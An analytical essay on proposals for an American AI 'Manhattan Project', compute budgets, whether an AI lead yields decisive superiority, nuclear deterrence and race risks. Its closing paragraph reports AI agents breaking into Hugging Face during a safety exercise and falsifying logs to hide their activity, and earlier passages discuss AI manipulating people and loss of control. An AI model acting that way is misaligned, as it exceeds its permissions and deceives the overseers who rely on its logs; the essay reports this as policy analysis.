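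The project would have allies at two levels. At one level, a small group of democracies would build superintelligence together, including Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and NATO members for their industry. Aschenbrenner's model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and agreed not to use the bomb against others without mutual consent. If the new coalition copied that clause, its members would have a veto over how Washington used superintelligence. Aschenbrenner says allies would provide "helpful checks and balances", but not whether he would give them a veto.

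The second level is a nonproliferation regime for everyone else. Other countries, including non-democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the coalition would not use it offensively against them. In return they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses with military potential. These terms restrict one technology, whereas Amodei's coalition asks governments to change how they treat their citizens. An autocrat could therefore accept Aschenbrenner's terms more easily, but only if he trusted the coalition's promise. The United States would enforce the regime if necessary, which would require decisive superiority.

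Aschenbrenner calls a government project inevitable. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. It argues that electricity, steel, explosives and computing are all essential to military power, yet the state is mostly a customer for them, and often not the largest. Nationalising them would have been expensive, and governments could protect their secrets and keep their technological edge without it.

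The list shows that military importance is not enough to produce a national project. It is weaker evidence about a technology that could give one country an overwhelming advantage within a year or two. Electricity spread to every industrial power over decades, so no country had a chance to monopolise it. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be much more like nuclear weapons. If he is wrong about how fast it will arrive, ordinary procurement may well be enough.

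### The idea reaches Washington

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members voted for the report as a whole, so the vote shows that none of them found this recommendation unacceptable, but it is weak evidence of how strongly each member supported it.

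The Commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign contracts lasting several years with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, because a company is unlikely to build a data centre for a customer whose funding might run out within a year. It also proposed that the secretary of defence give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system the government uses to move defence orders up the queue. Suppliers must fill DX orders before commercial orders and lower-rated defence orders.

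These two powers would give a project money and first claim on supplies. The recommendation does not specify which agency would run the programme, what it would cost, or whether the companies would merge, and it does not cover secrecy. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, later promoted Pax Silica.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made a more detailed proposal shortly before Trump took office in January 2025. Its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* recommended several parallel "moonshot" programmes. One would put a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where permits are faster, with a general in command under the president's AI adviser. SCSP took this structure from Operation Warp Speed, the government's Covid vaccine programme. A steering committee would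 set up the programmes within six months, and a national infrastructure bank would attract private money with cheap loans, guarantees and investments.

The memo argued for urgency on the grounds that China was better organised for AGI, even though American companies had better models. It named two Beijing research institutes whose stated aim was AGI and noted that the United States had no national AGI programme. Two institutes are rather thin evidence of a Chinese crash programme. The memo also left the largest question open, asking the new administration, under the heading of nationalisation, to "clarify the roles and responsibilities" of government and companies.

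SCSP wanted several projects because it thought AGI depended on more than hardware, so the country could try different approaches at once. Variety protects against every project making the same mistake. But it also divides the available chips among the projects, and pooling chips is one of the main advantages a government project could offer.

### Gladstone's plan for security and money

The most complete design comes from Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, laboratory staff and constitutional lawyers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that the United States cannot have a real lead until it secures its laboratories, because China can steal whatever they discover. It proposes delaying China's progress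 and securing American research before speeding up the work on superintelligence.

Much of their concern is about equipment. Most electrical substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of the controller chips that monitor servers and keep working when the servers are switched off. Anyone who compromised those chips could gain access to the servers. Moving production to the United States or its allies would take years.

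This creates a problem for Aschenbrenner's timetable. He expects the government to act after a shock, but by then it would be too late to replace the suspect parts, and the project would have to run on them. Harris and Harris think Congress would probably pay for a full project only after AI had shown abilities resembling those of a weapon of mass destruction, and that the chance to build the project securely would then have gone. They therefore recommend starting the security work now, whether or not a project follows.

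Their claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory is harder to assess. They cite public cases, such as a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, but the wider claim rests largely on anonymous interviews, and the published version is heavily redacted. The evidence that the laboratories are poorly protected is stronger than the evidence that China has penetrated all of them.

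Harris and Harris would give overall responsibility to the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, nuclear security and large infrastructure. They would not let it run the research. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted, including some inside government, doubted that officials could manage such fast and unpredictable work from day to day. The department would supervise the project and closely monitor its security, whether the systems remain under control, and who can give them orders.

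Companies and their investors would continue to pay for most of the research. Harris and Harris point out that the largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget. To keep that money coming, the project would sell any model it judged safe to release and pass the profits to the original investors. The government would pay for security, control research and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. Congress would provide this money on a "no-year" basis, so the project could keep any unspent funds at the end of the financial year.

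A project that depends on sales would have to keep releasing models. The more of its best work it kept secret, the less it could sell, and investors would press for release when officials wanted to wait. Harris and Harris would limit sales to models that can be sold securely, but investors would back the project partly because they expected there to be enough of those models.

### Who would own it

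The proposals contain four models of ownership, and some combine more than one.

| Model | Who employs the researchers | Who decides what to build | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | The state | The state | Keeping staff and compensating shareholders |
| Merged laboratories | A joint venture | The state, through the venture's managers | Sharing profits and control among former rivals |
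| Contractors | Separate companies | The state, for the work it pays for | Dependence on a few suppliers with other interests |
| State control of a few functions | Companies | Companies, within security and safety rules | Rules that reach into most decisions |

Nationalisation gives the state the clearest authority, but it would turn some of the best-paid engineers in the world into government employees, and many might leave. The idea has had supporters inside the industry. While Harris and Harris were preparing an earlier report, a researcher privately urged one of them, during a laboratory tour, to recommend it. Aschenbrenner thinks nationalisation is possible but does not expect it. He notes that even his milder version gives companies an unusually large role in a technology he compares to weapons of mass destruction, since the United States has never let a company possess a finished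 nuclear weapon.

A merger would pool the chips and end the race between American laboratories. The companies' owners would have to agree on what each company was worth. Harris and Harris suggest dividing revenue according to the companies' market value at the time of the merger, and warn that this could give the companies too much influence over the government. The merged venture would have no domestic competitor, so the government could not turn to another supplier if it performed badly.

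The contractor model fits the Commission's recommendation best. It keeps the companies separate, leaves them free to serve other customers, and would be the least disruptive way to start. But an AI company would probably use much the same research for its military and commercial models, whereas a fighter aircraft built for a government usually can't be sold to anyone else. Officials would find it difficult to keep the military work secret while the same people worked on the commercial models.

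Harris and Harris's plan is closest to the fourth model, though they also consider a merger. A state agency that controlled only a few functions could direct much of the research without owning anything. Security rules determine which researchers a laboratory can hire and which machines it can use, and control rules could determine whether it may train its next model. Whether this would amount to a national project depends on whether officials only refuse permission or also choose the goals.

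### What a Manhattan-sized budget would buy

At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of US GDP, which Berg and Ho convert to about $122 billion a year today. Apollo took 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion. To see how much computing this would buy, they assume that a project spends the Apollo figure in each of three years, with 80 per cent going on hardware. Their starting point is the Nvidia H100 chip, which delivers about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second for each dollar, and they assume that chips improve by 30 per cent a year. A training run lasting 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would then use:

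0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations

The factor of 0.4 accounts for chips running well below their full speed, and the factor of 2 accounts for the faster speed of less precise arithmetic. A budget the size of the Manhattan Project's would buy about half as much.

Berg and Ho also make an estimate from Nvidia's projected sales to American companies. If most of those chips went to a single project, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. They settle on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times the size of the run that produced GPT-4 and about 500 times the largest run known when they wrote in July 2025.

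Companies are also scaling up training without a national project. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. It estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train. If growth continues at that rate, a company would reach 2 × 10²⁹ around 2029. A project that worked as planned might therefore have gained the United States a year or two.

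Private spending is now far larger than the historical budgets. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) gives a total for the four companies that is three times the Apollo figure and about six times the Manhattan one. Not all of that money goes to AI, but the government would still struggle to add much to it. The government could more easily concentrate the computing power that companies already have. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have, and would bring larger models forward by about a year even if nothing else changed.

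Their estimate leaves out the losses that pooling would cause. Companies use many of these chips to answer customers' requests. If a project took the chips for 100 days, the companies would lose revenue that helps pay for the next generation of chips, and customers would lose a service they might by then depend on.

Berg and Ho expect chip supply to limit the project before power does. The 27 million chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Large power stations usually take around five years to build, but companies were already planning to add 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act, a law it invoked more than 100 times during the pandemic, to put the project's orders first.

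They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan might persuade Congress to start a project and also cut off the project's chip supply. They also note that very large training runs need a series of smaller trial runs first, which more money does little to speed up. The end-2027 date assumed that concentrated spending would begin soon, but no such project had started by late 2026. The estimate covers only the quantity of computing, not whether a model trained on that scale would be the superintelligence that Aschenbrenner expects.

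### What Washington has done since 2025

American officials like the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy had made it repeatedly by the summer of 2025, according to Berg and Ho. But the government's measures have few of the four features of a national project.

The US government does little to direct the development of advanced AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, aimed mainly to remove regulations, speed up the building of data centres and promote exports. The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, but leaves the development of frontier models to companies.

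In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The agreement is voluntary and concerns how companies supervise their own work. It did not give the government the power to tell them what to build.

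The Super Intelligence Force, under intelligence director Jay Clayton, followed days later. Its job is to coordinate the agencies that already deal with AI. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force's charter is to review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and to suggest better ways to respond. It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on what the government's role should be. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not be a research laboratory, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* says the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator.

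The Commerce Department's restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 was probably the strongest use of state power over AI so far, but stopping a release is still regulation. Trump has shown interest in the government buying shares in AI companies, which would be a step towards state ownership, but a minority stake alone would not let officials set the research agenda.

The US government has done little more about priority claims on computing power. The Action Plan recommended that the Pentagon arrange priority access for national emergencies. This would help prepare for a project, but it would not give the government first claim in normal times, and neither the Accord nor the Force does so.

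The clearest change on secrecy is that the intelligence chief now leads AI policy. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the Justice Department's new body has tasks that include coordinating prosecutions, acting as the department's contact with Clayton's Force, and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". These changes could make theft riskier, but they stop well short of moving researchers into classified facilities, and the companies still sell their models to the public.

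Official thinking comes closest to Aschenbrenner's on the goal. Clayton said in October that the risk of not being first was high, and that being first would help the country deal with AI's other risks. Aschenbrenner makes almost the same argument for a lead. But the Force must also protect consumers and consult religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Nobody has asked it to build a particular system, and the government wants American companies to be the ones in first place.

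### How the forecast has held up

Aschenbrenner was right that the idea would move quickly from San Francisco to Washington. He expected officials to ask about a Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027, but the Commission recommended one in 2024. He was also right that the security agencies would become more involved. By October 2026, lawmakers in both parties were alarmed by researchers' warnings about AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, and the president had put an intelligence official in charge.

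The more specific predictions have not come true so far. The leading laboratories remain competitors, their researchers have not moved to a secret site, and Congress has not appropriated trillions of dollars for chips and power. The United States leads a coalition, Pax Silica, but its members are not building superintelligence together.

Aschenbrenner's window runs to the end of 2028, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong. The forecast is also hard to disprove, because he says that the security state will become heavily involved "in one form or another", and a few large defence contracts might fit that description. A fairer test is whether officials, rather than company executives, decide what the leading laboratories build next, and by late 2026 they did not.

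Aschenbrenner thought that once the government recognised superintelligence as close, it would feel compelled to take control. Part of the evidence against him is that the first step has happened without the second. Trump's executive order of 29 September on the term "super intelligence" says that today's leading systems have gone beyond what people used to mean by artificial intelligence, but his administration still wants private companies to continue the work with light regulation. Officials may have adopted the word without believing in the military revolution that Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring, or they may believe in it and think companies will get there faster.

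Clayton's report on the government's role, due around the start of February 2027, could affect the prospects for a national project. The new Congress could too. It will have taken office by then, with Democratic majorities that Engadget expects to investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration, and it would have to fund any project on Aschenbrenner's scale.

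## Would a lead in AI become decisive superiority?

Aschenbrenner's project and Amodei's coalition both assume that being ahead in AI is worth far more than being ahead in most technologies. American companies have led the world in search engines and smartphones without giving Washington much power over Beijing. Advocates of dominance think AI is different because of a chain of four steps:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
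2. The leader therefore improves faster than its rivals, and its lead widens.
3. The leader turns better AI into better weapons and faster economic growth.
4. Rivals can no longer catch up or resist.

Any step from a lead in AI to decisive superiority can fail. For example, a country might get steadily further ahead in AI while its rivals' nuclear weapons still protect them.

### Does AI research feed on itself?

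In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of the code at Anthropic and substantially speeding up work on its next models. He is well placed to know, but his company benefits if people believe it. The second step requires a stronger effect than the one he describes. If AI made research three times faster but provided no further speedup, the leader would gain ground for a while, and rivals would regain it once they had similar tools. The lead keeps widening only if each generation of models speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

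A shortage of chips could stop AI from accelerating its own development. Anthropic argues that the country with more chips has an advantage because experiments need computing power, but even a million AI researchers in one laboratory would have to share its limited supply. Errors could also stop the acceleration. Kannegieter warned in 2024 that an AI researcher that made up even a small share of its results would soon base new work on them. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the problem would return if they began to produce research faster than people could check it.

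Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, models what happens to a leader and a follower under different assumptions about this feedback. The most important quantity is the rate at which a gap in technology grows or shrinks by itself. Economists usually expect it to shrink, because rivals copy and old research loses its value, by about 15 per cent a year on a standard estimate. Sytsma allows the rate to be anywhere from −0.30 to +0.50 a year. He gets the upper limit from a short calculation:

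0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

The 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of AI software progress, equivalent to a doubling every six months. The 4 is how many times faster progress might become if AI did the research. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress improves the quality of the technology in general, and that rivals fail to copy a quarter of the extra speed. The result depends heavily on the last assumption, and the rate would be about 0.2 if rivals failed to copy a tenth instead of a quarter.

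He ran thousands of simulations, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The gap eventually closed in about a fifth of them, however long the head start was. But a longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. With 3 months, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 46 per cent of runs, depending on how quickly investment adjusted. With 24 months, the figure was 58 to 62 per cent. So in this model, whether a lead lasts depends much more on the feedback than on the lead's initial size.

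These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Sytsma picked the growth rate of the technology gap at random from his range, with every value equally likely, so more than 60 per cent of the runs had self-reinforcing research built in. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

A lead can also widen without self-improving AI. Customers' use of a model produces data that improves it, and a better model attracts more customers. In Sytsma's model, when hardware is plentiful, this loop makes a lead grow if

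βρ > λₓλ_z

where β is how strongly use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which gaps in technology and use close by themselves. If both gaps close at 0.2 a year and both effects have a strength of 0.9, then 0.81 is far greater than 0.04 and the lead grows. If both gaps close at 0.25 and the effects are only 0.05 and 0.1, the lead disappears. But only 2 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap got there by this loop alone. Another 80 got there because the leader reinvested its income in hardware, and the remaining 96 per cent involved self-reinforcing research. Even those took about ten years on average, so a government hoping for decisive economic superiority would probably have to keep the same policy through several elections.

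### The lead in chips and the lead in models

Anthropic cites a forecast that puts Huawei at 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The same figures appear in Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The paper generously assumes that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's percentage still falls because McGuire expects Nvidia's total computing power to grow faster.

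Nvidia gives a more favourable account of Chinese chips. A spokesperson told The Wire China that leading Chinese models designed for domestic hardware proved that China could build competitive AI systems. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, so it has a reason to present the controls as pointless. Epoch AI describes Huawei's 2026 plans as ambitious, with more computing power in each chip and many more chips connected into a single system. But Nvidia's chips are improving too, and the company claims that its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous one.

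Huawei's output is also a poor measure of China's computing power, because Chinese companies buy, smuggle and rent American chips. Estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary widely. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared the computing power each country would get from chips made in 2026, while CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counted the AI chips each would have by the end of 2025.

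| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | Output of Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | About 25 times |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Output of Nvidia and Huawei, 2027 | About 50 times |
| A study cited by Anthropic | Computing power available if controls become tighter | About 11 times |
| Institute for Progress | Computing power made in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
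| Institute for Progress | The same, with unrestricted exports of the H200 chip | 1.2 to 6.7 times |
| CSIS | Number of AI chips at the end of 2025 | About 3 times |

CSIS notes that its threefold figure understates the gap in computing power, since a simple count treats weak and strong chips alike. The two estimates from the Institute for Progress differ only because of exports. Freely selling the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, could remove most of the American advantage in new computing power. The Institute separately estimated that China could even end up slightly ahead if Nvidia sold it large numbers of another chip, the B30A, and all other American AI chip companies sold it comparable chips.

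Washington has already moved partly in that direction. An American rule allows exports of chips up to the level of the H200 and caps them at half of sales to US customers. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that this could let China buy about 890,000 chips. The Institute for Progress puts the ceiling at one million, and calculates that that many chips would provide about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year.

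By Anthropic's estimate, the best Chinese models were "at least several months" behind in May 2026, a surprisingly small gap given such a large American advantage in chips. The company attributes this small gap to smuggling, rented chips and distillation. If it is right, tighter controls would turn more of the chip advantage into a lead in models. But Chinese laboratories also have excellent researchers, as Anthropic acknowledges, and ideas spread in ways that export controls don't affect.

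### What a lead of months is worth

Suppose AI capability doubles every four months, the follower improves at the same pace, and nobody copies anything. A four-month lead would then make the leader twice as capable as the follower. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be three to six doublings, making the leader 8 to 64 times as capable.

If progress accelerated so that capability doubled every two months, a developer with a 12-month lead would have 64 times the capability of its rival. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this effect to a bicycle race, in which the distance between riders grows on a downhill stretch even though the gap in time stays the same.

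These multiples don't measure military strength. If capability means the length of task a model can complete, a model eight times ahead might finish an eight-day project when its rival could manage only one day's work, but that wouldn't make its owner's army eight times stronger. Many military problems also have a threshold. A small improvement might be enough to find a flaw in an enemy's software, while a model 64 times better might still be unable to locate a submarine if the sea masks the signals needed to find it.

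The length of the lead in months is easier to relate to military plans. A leader that is 12 months ahead has roughly a year to do something decisive before its rival matches its current model. Sytsma estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. AI might shorten these times, but if the leader's plan depended on new factories, its rival would probably match its original model before they opened. The leader would need newer models to stay ahead, so the plan depends on the feedback in the first two steps, or on a lead that it can renew every year.

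### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing until the others hardly mattered. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a tentative analysis of this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, and countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. AI that could do both mental and physical work would change this, because a country could use its output to build more AI and robots, which are in effect more workers, and they would produce more output. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger. Forethought uses a simple equation for this:

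Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k sets the overall pace. A country that starts twice as large grows twice as fast, and its share of world output keeps rising. (Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much.)

Trade makes this harder, since countries that trade with each other grow like one economy. A leader with a quarter of world output would fall behind if all other countries formed a trading bloc, so it needs more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

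No country can make everything it needs. Before the United States could make advanced chips alone, it would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows. Forethought expects that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A country whose economy was doubling every year might accept that loss for lasting dominance, or threaten a break to get better terms.

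The objection that Forethought takes most seriously is that followers can copy what the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century partly by doing this. OpenAI made systems similar to its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing the model and publishing a graph showing that it performed better with more computing time. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI might be most profitable when it helps German workers build robots in German factories, but the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots.

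To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making some of their most profitable sales. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. In the version it thinks most likely, the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

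Several of the proposals would make such an effort harder. Pax Silica and the American export programme spread AI infrastructure abroad, and Amodei's coalition would attract members by sharing the benefits of AI. A coalition could share only with its members, but each new member would be another place from which the technology could leak.

A commenter on the version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* posted to the forum LessWrong thinks that leaks matter less than they seem. Spying and copying happen at human speed, so a country in the middle of an intelligence explosion could make discoveries faster than its rivals could steal them. This is a good reply to concerns about ordinary industrial espionage, but it works less well for model weights, because a thief who copies them gets the AIs that do the research as well as their discoveries.

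Forethought also considers the resources of space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that used a temporary lead to claim most of the rest could make that lead permanent. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of the world economy could claim much more than 60 per cent of those resources, especially if other countries anticipated the attempt.

### How long it would take

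A second calculation shows how much depends on the growth rate. Suppose a state starts with 26 per cent of world output, about the American share, and the rest of the world grows by 5 per cent a year. To reach 90 per cent, the ratio of its output to everyone else's has to rise from 26:74 to 90:10, an increase of about 25.6 times. If the state grows at a rate g, this takes

ln(25.6) / ln((1 + g) / 1.05) years

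| Yearly growth of the leader | Years to reach 50% of world output | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8% | 29 | 91 |
| 10% | 22 | 70 |
| 20% | 8 | 24 |
| 30% | 5 | 15 |
| 100% | 2 | 5 |

The first row uses RAND's estimate, from a model of the years to 2045, that embracing AI agents could raise growth by 3.8 percentage points. The second and third rows cover the 10 to 20 per cent growth that Amodei thinks possible. The last two are illustrative assumptions, far outside what any large economy has sustained. The leader becomes dominant within a few years only if growth is faster than even Amodei suggests.

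The table also assumes that the rest of the world keeps growing at 5 per cent while one country grows several times as fast, which means almost none of the leader's technology reaches anyone else. If the others grew at 20 per cent by copying, a leader growing at 30 per cent would need about 40 years to reach 90 per cent of world output.

### From better AI to better weapons

Anthropic expects that when a new model is better at targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drones, the government that controls it will be able to deploy it militarily "in weeks, not years". The company's best evidence concerns software. With access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to selected partners, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. An attacker with exclusive access to such a model could have exploited similar flaws in other software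 just as quickly.

Equipment and organisations change more slowly than AI, as the political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. Even if AI produced a brilliant design for a swarm of drones, someone would have to build factories, organise production and fit the drones into an army. That would take thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests, and better AI can advise those people but can't make them agree.

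Amodei might reply that AI could speed up manufacturing as well as design, and that a country without comparable AI would be "outsmarted at every turn". He is probably right that a large lead would make a great difference in a conventional war. A lead in cyberattack seems the most likely to matter within months, though defenders can often repair flaws once they find them. Building new weapons in large numbers would take longer, and a rival could use that time to catch up or prepare.

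Economic size is an even poorer guide to what a country can force others to do. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been helpless against a great power unless it had a strong ally. Its small nuclear arsenal now protects it from invasion, and the United States, though vastly richer, has not been able to make it give up its weapons. A country that reached 90 per cent of world output might still be unable to invade a nuclear-armed rival with 5 per cent.

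### Would nuclear deterrence hold?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani said that a first strike would be suicidal as long as both sides have this ability. Lalwani added that deterrence has long made it difficult for states to fully impose their political preferences on nuclear-armed rivals. Decisive superiority over China or Russia would mean being able to fully impose those preferences on them.

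Amodei is "not totally sure" that deterrence would survive powerful AI. AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He also suggests that a country could fall to surveillance and propaganda without a clear moment at which a nuclear response made sense. He accepts that none of this may be feasible but considers the stakes too high to rely on that. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large lead in AI could undermine mutual deterrence. If an attacker could destroy its enemy's forces in a first strike, a great-power war might begin and end within hours.

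Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make such a strike reliable. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same time, in an operation it could never rehearse under real conditions. If there were 100 targets and the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would destroy them all only about 37 per cent of the time. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance against each, at least one would survive in about one attempt out of ten. A flaw shared by all the defender's communications would break that independence and could make the attacker's task much easier, so Fearon wants nuclear systems kept strictly separate from outside networks.

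The defender can also respond by adding decoys, choosing its movements at random, and developing weapons that missile defences cannot stop. Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that even the most intelligent computer may be unable to combine sensor data well enough to find every weapon, because the necessary information is missing.

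Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less certain than Fearon but also doubt that AI would easily disarm a nuclear power. The weapons use old technology and are not networked, and seawater limits how far a submarine's engine noise can carry usable information. They expect threatened countries to protect their arsenals further, possibly by dangerous means such as letting more people order a launch or automating retaliation. Deterrence might then survive, but with a higher risk of accidental war.

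Fearon makes a large exception for AI that could control the minds of leaders or of the people who handle nuclear weapons, in which case he would expect deterrence to fail. He regards such control as close to magic, and adds that a country facing it would have worse problems than its missiles. Amodei fears similar manipulation and takes it more seriously. He believes that a model that knew people well over several years might be able to "essentially brainwash" many of them. Evidence about how far AI can change the minds of trained people who know they are targets would therefore be more useful than another estimate of missile accuracy.

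AI could also make nuclear powers nervous long before a first strike became practical. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a RAND report which warned that a country might become less confident in its ability to retaliate if an enemy got even modestly better at combining data about that country's missiles. China has more reason to worry than Russia because its arsenal is smaller.

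A government needs less certainty to prepare its own defence than to dictate terms to a rival. Even a 10 per cent chance that a rival's AI could disable its weapons is a good reason to prepare. But before trying to dictate terms to China, it would need to be almost certain that Chinese weapons would fail, since a mistake could lead to the destruction of several of its own cities. Amodei's doubts about deterrence are therefore a reasonable argument for not letting an autocracy get far ahead, but they give a coalition of democracies little reason to believe it could coerce a nuclear power.

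A lead in AI could still change a great deal in places that nuclear weapons do not protect. Goldstein and Salib point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk nuclear war over it. Where nuclear threats are not credible, the side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win, and AI might give the leading country much better forces. They conclude that if the United States lost the AI race, it would probably still be able to defend its own territory but would lose much of its power elsewhere, such as its ability to oppose Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

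## How rivals would respond, and the risk of losing control in a race

The case for dominance depends on rivals being unable or unwilling to stop the leader. A government that expects to lose the race could take bigger risks to catch up, sabotage the leader's project, or ask for an agreement, but advocates of dominance mostly treat China as a slower competitor. The leader could also build a system that it can't control, in which case it would gain nothing by building it first.

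### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark brings several of these dangers together in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), his reply to Amodei. His argument has four steps:

1. If the democracies race to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too.
2. Both sides will cut corners on safety in order to win.
3. Researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.
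4. An AGI that nobody controls would harm the country that built it as much as its rivals.

Tegmark calls the race to dominate advanced AI a suicide race because both sides lose massively if either of them finishes. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser.

The claim about China is probably too strong. Chinese companies have their own reasons to build better models, so an American race would add to their efforts more than cause them. It is also unclear whether American restraint would have led to Chinese restraint. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at 2024 talks in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese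 officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

Few advocates of dominance dispute that racing makes developers less careful, and Aschenbrenner cites this danger as a reason to merge the American laboratories. Advocates disagree with Tegmark mainly because they expect developers to keep control of AGI. Tegmark's evidence in 2024 was that most safety training taught language models to avoid harmful statements, which he compared to teaching a committed Nazi to hide his views. Researchers had also barely begun to study systems that combine language models with memory and other tools. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling such a system. The lack of a plan showed that the problem was unsolved at the time, but not that AGI would arrive before a solution.

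He had better evidence by the summer of 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The incident shows that a leading company could fail to keep its own agents to their task. The damage was minimal, however, so it does not prove that a more capable system would escape control permanently.

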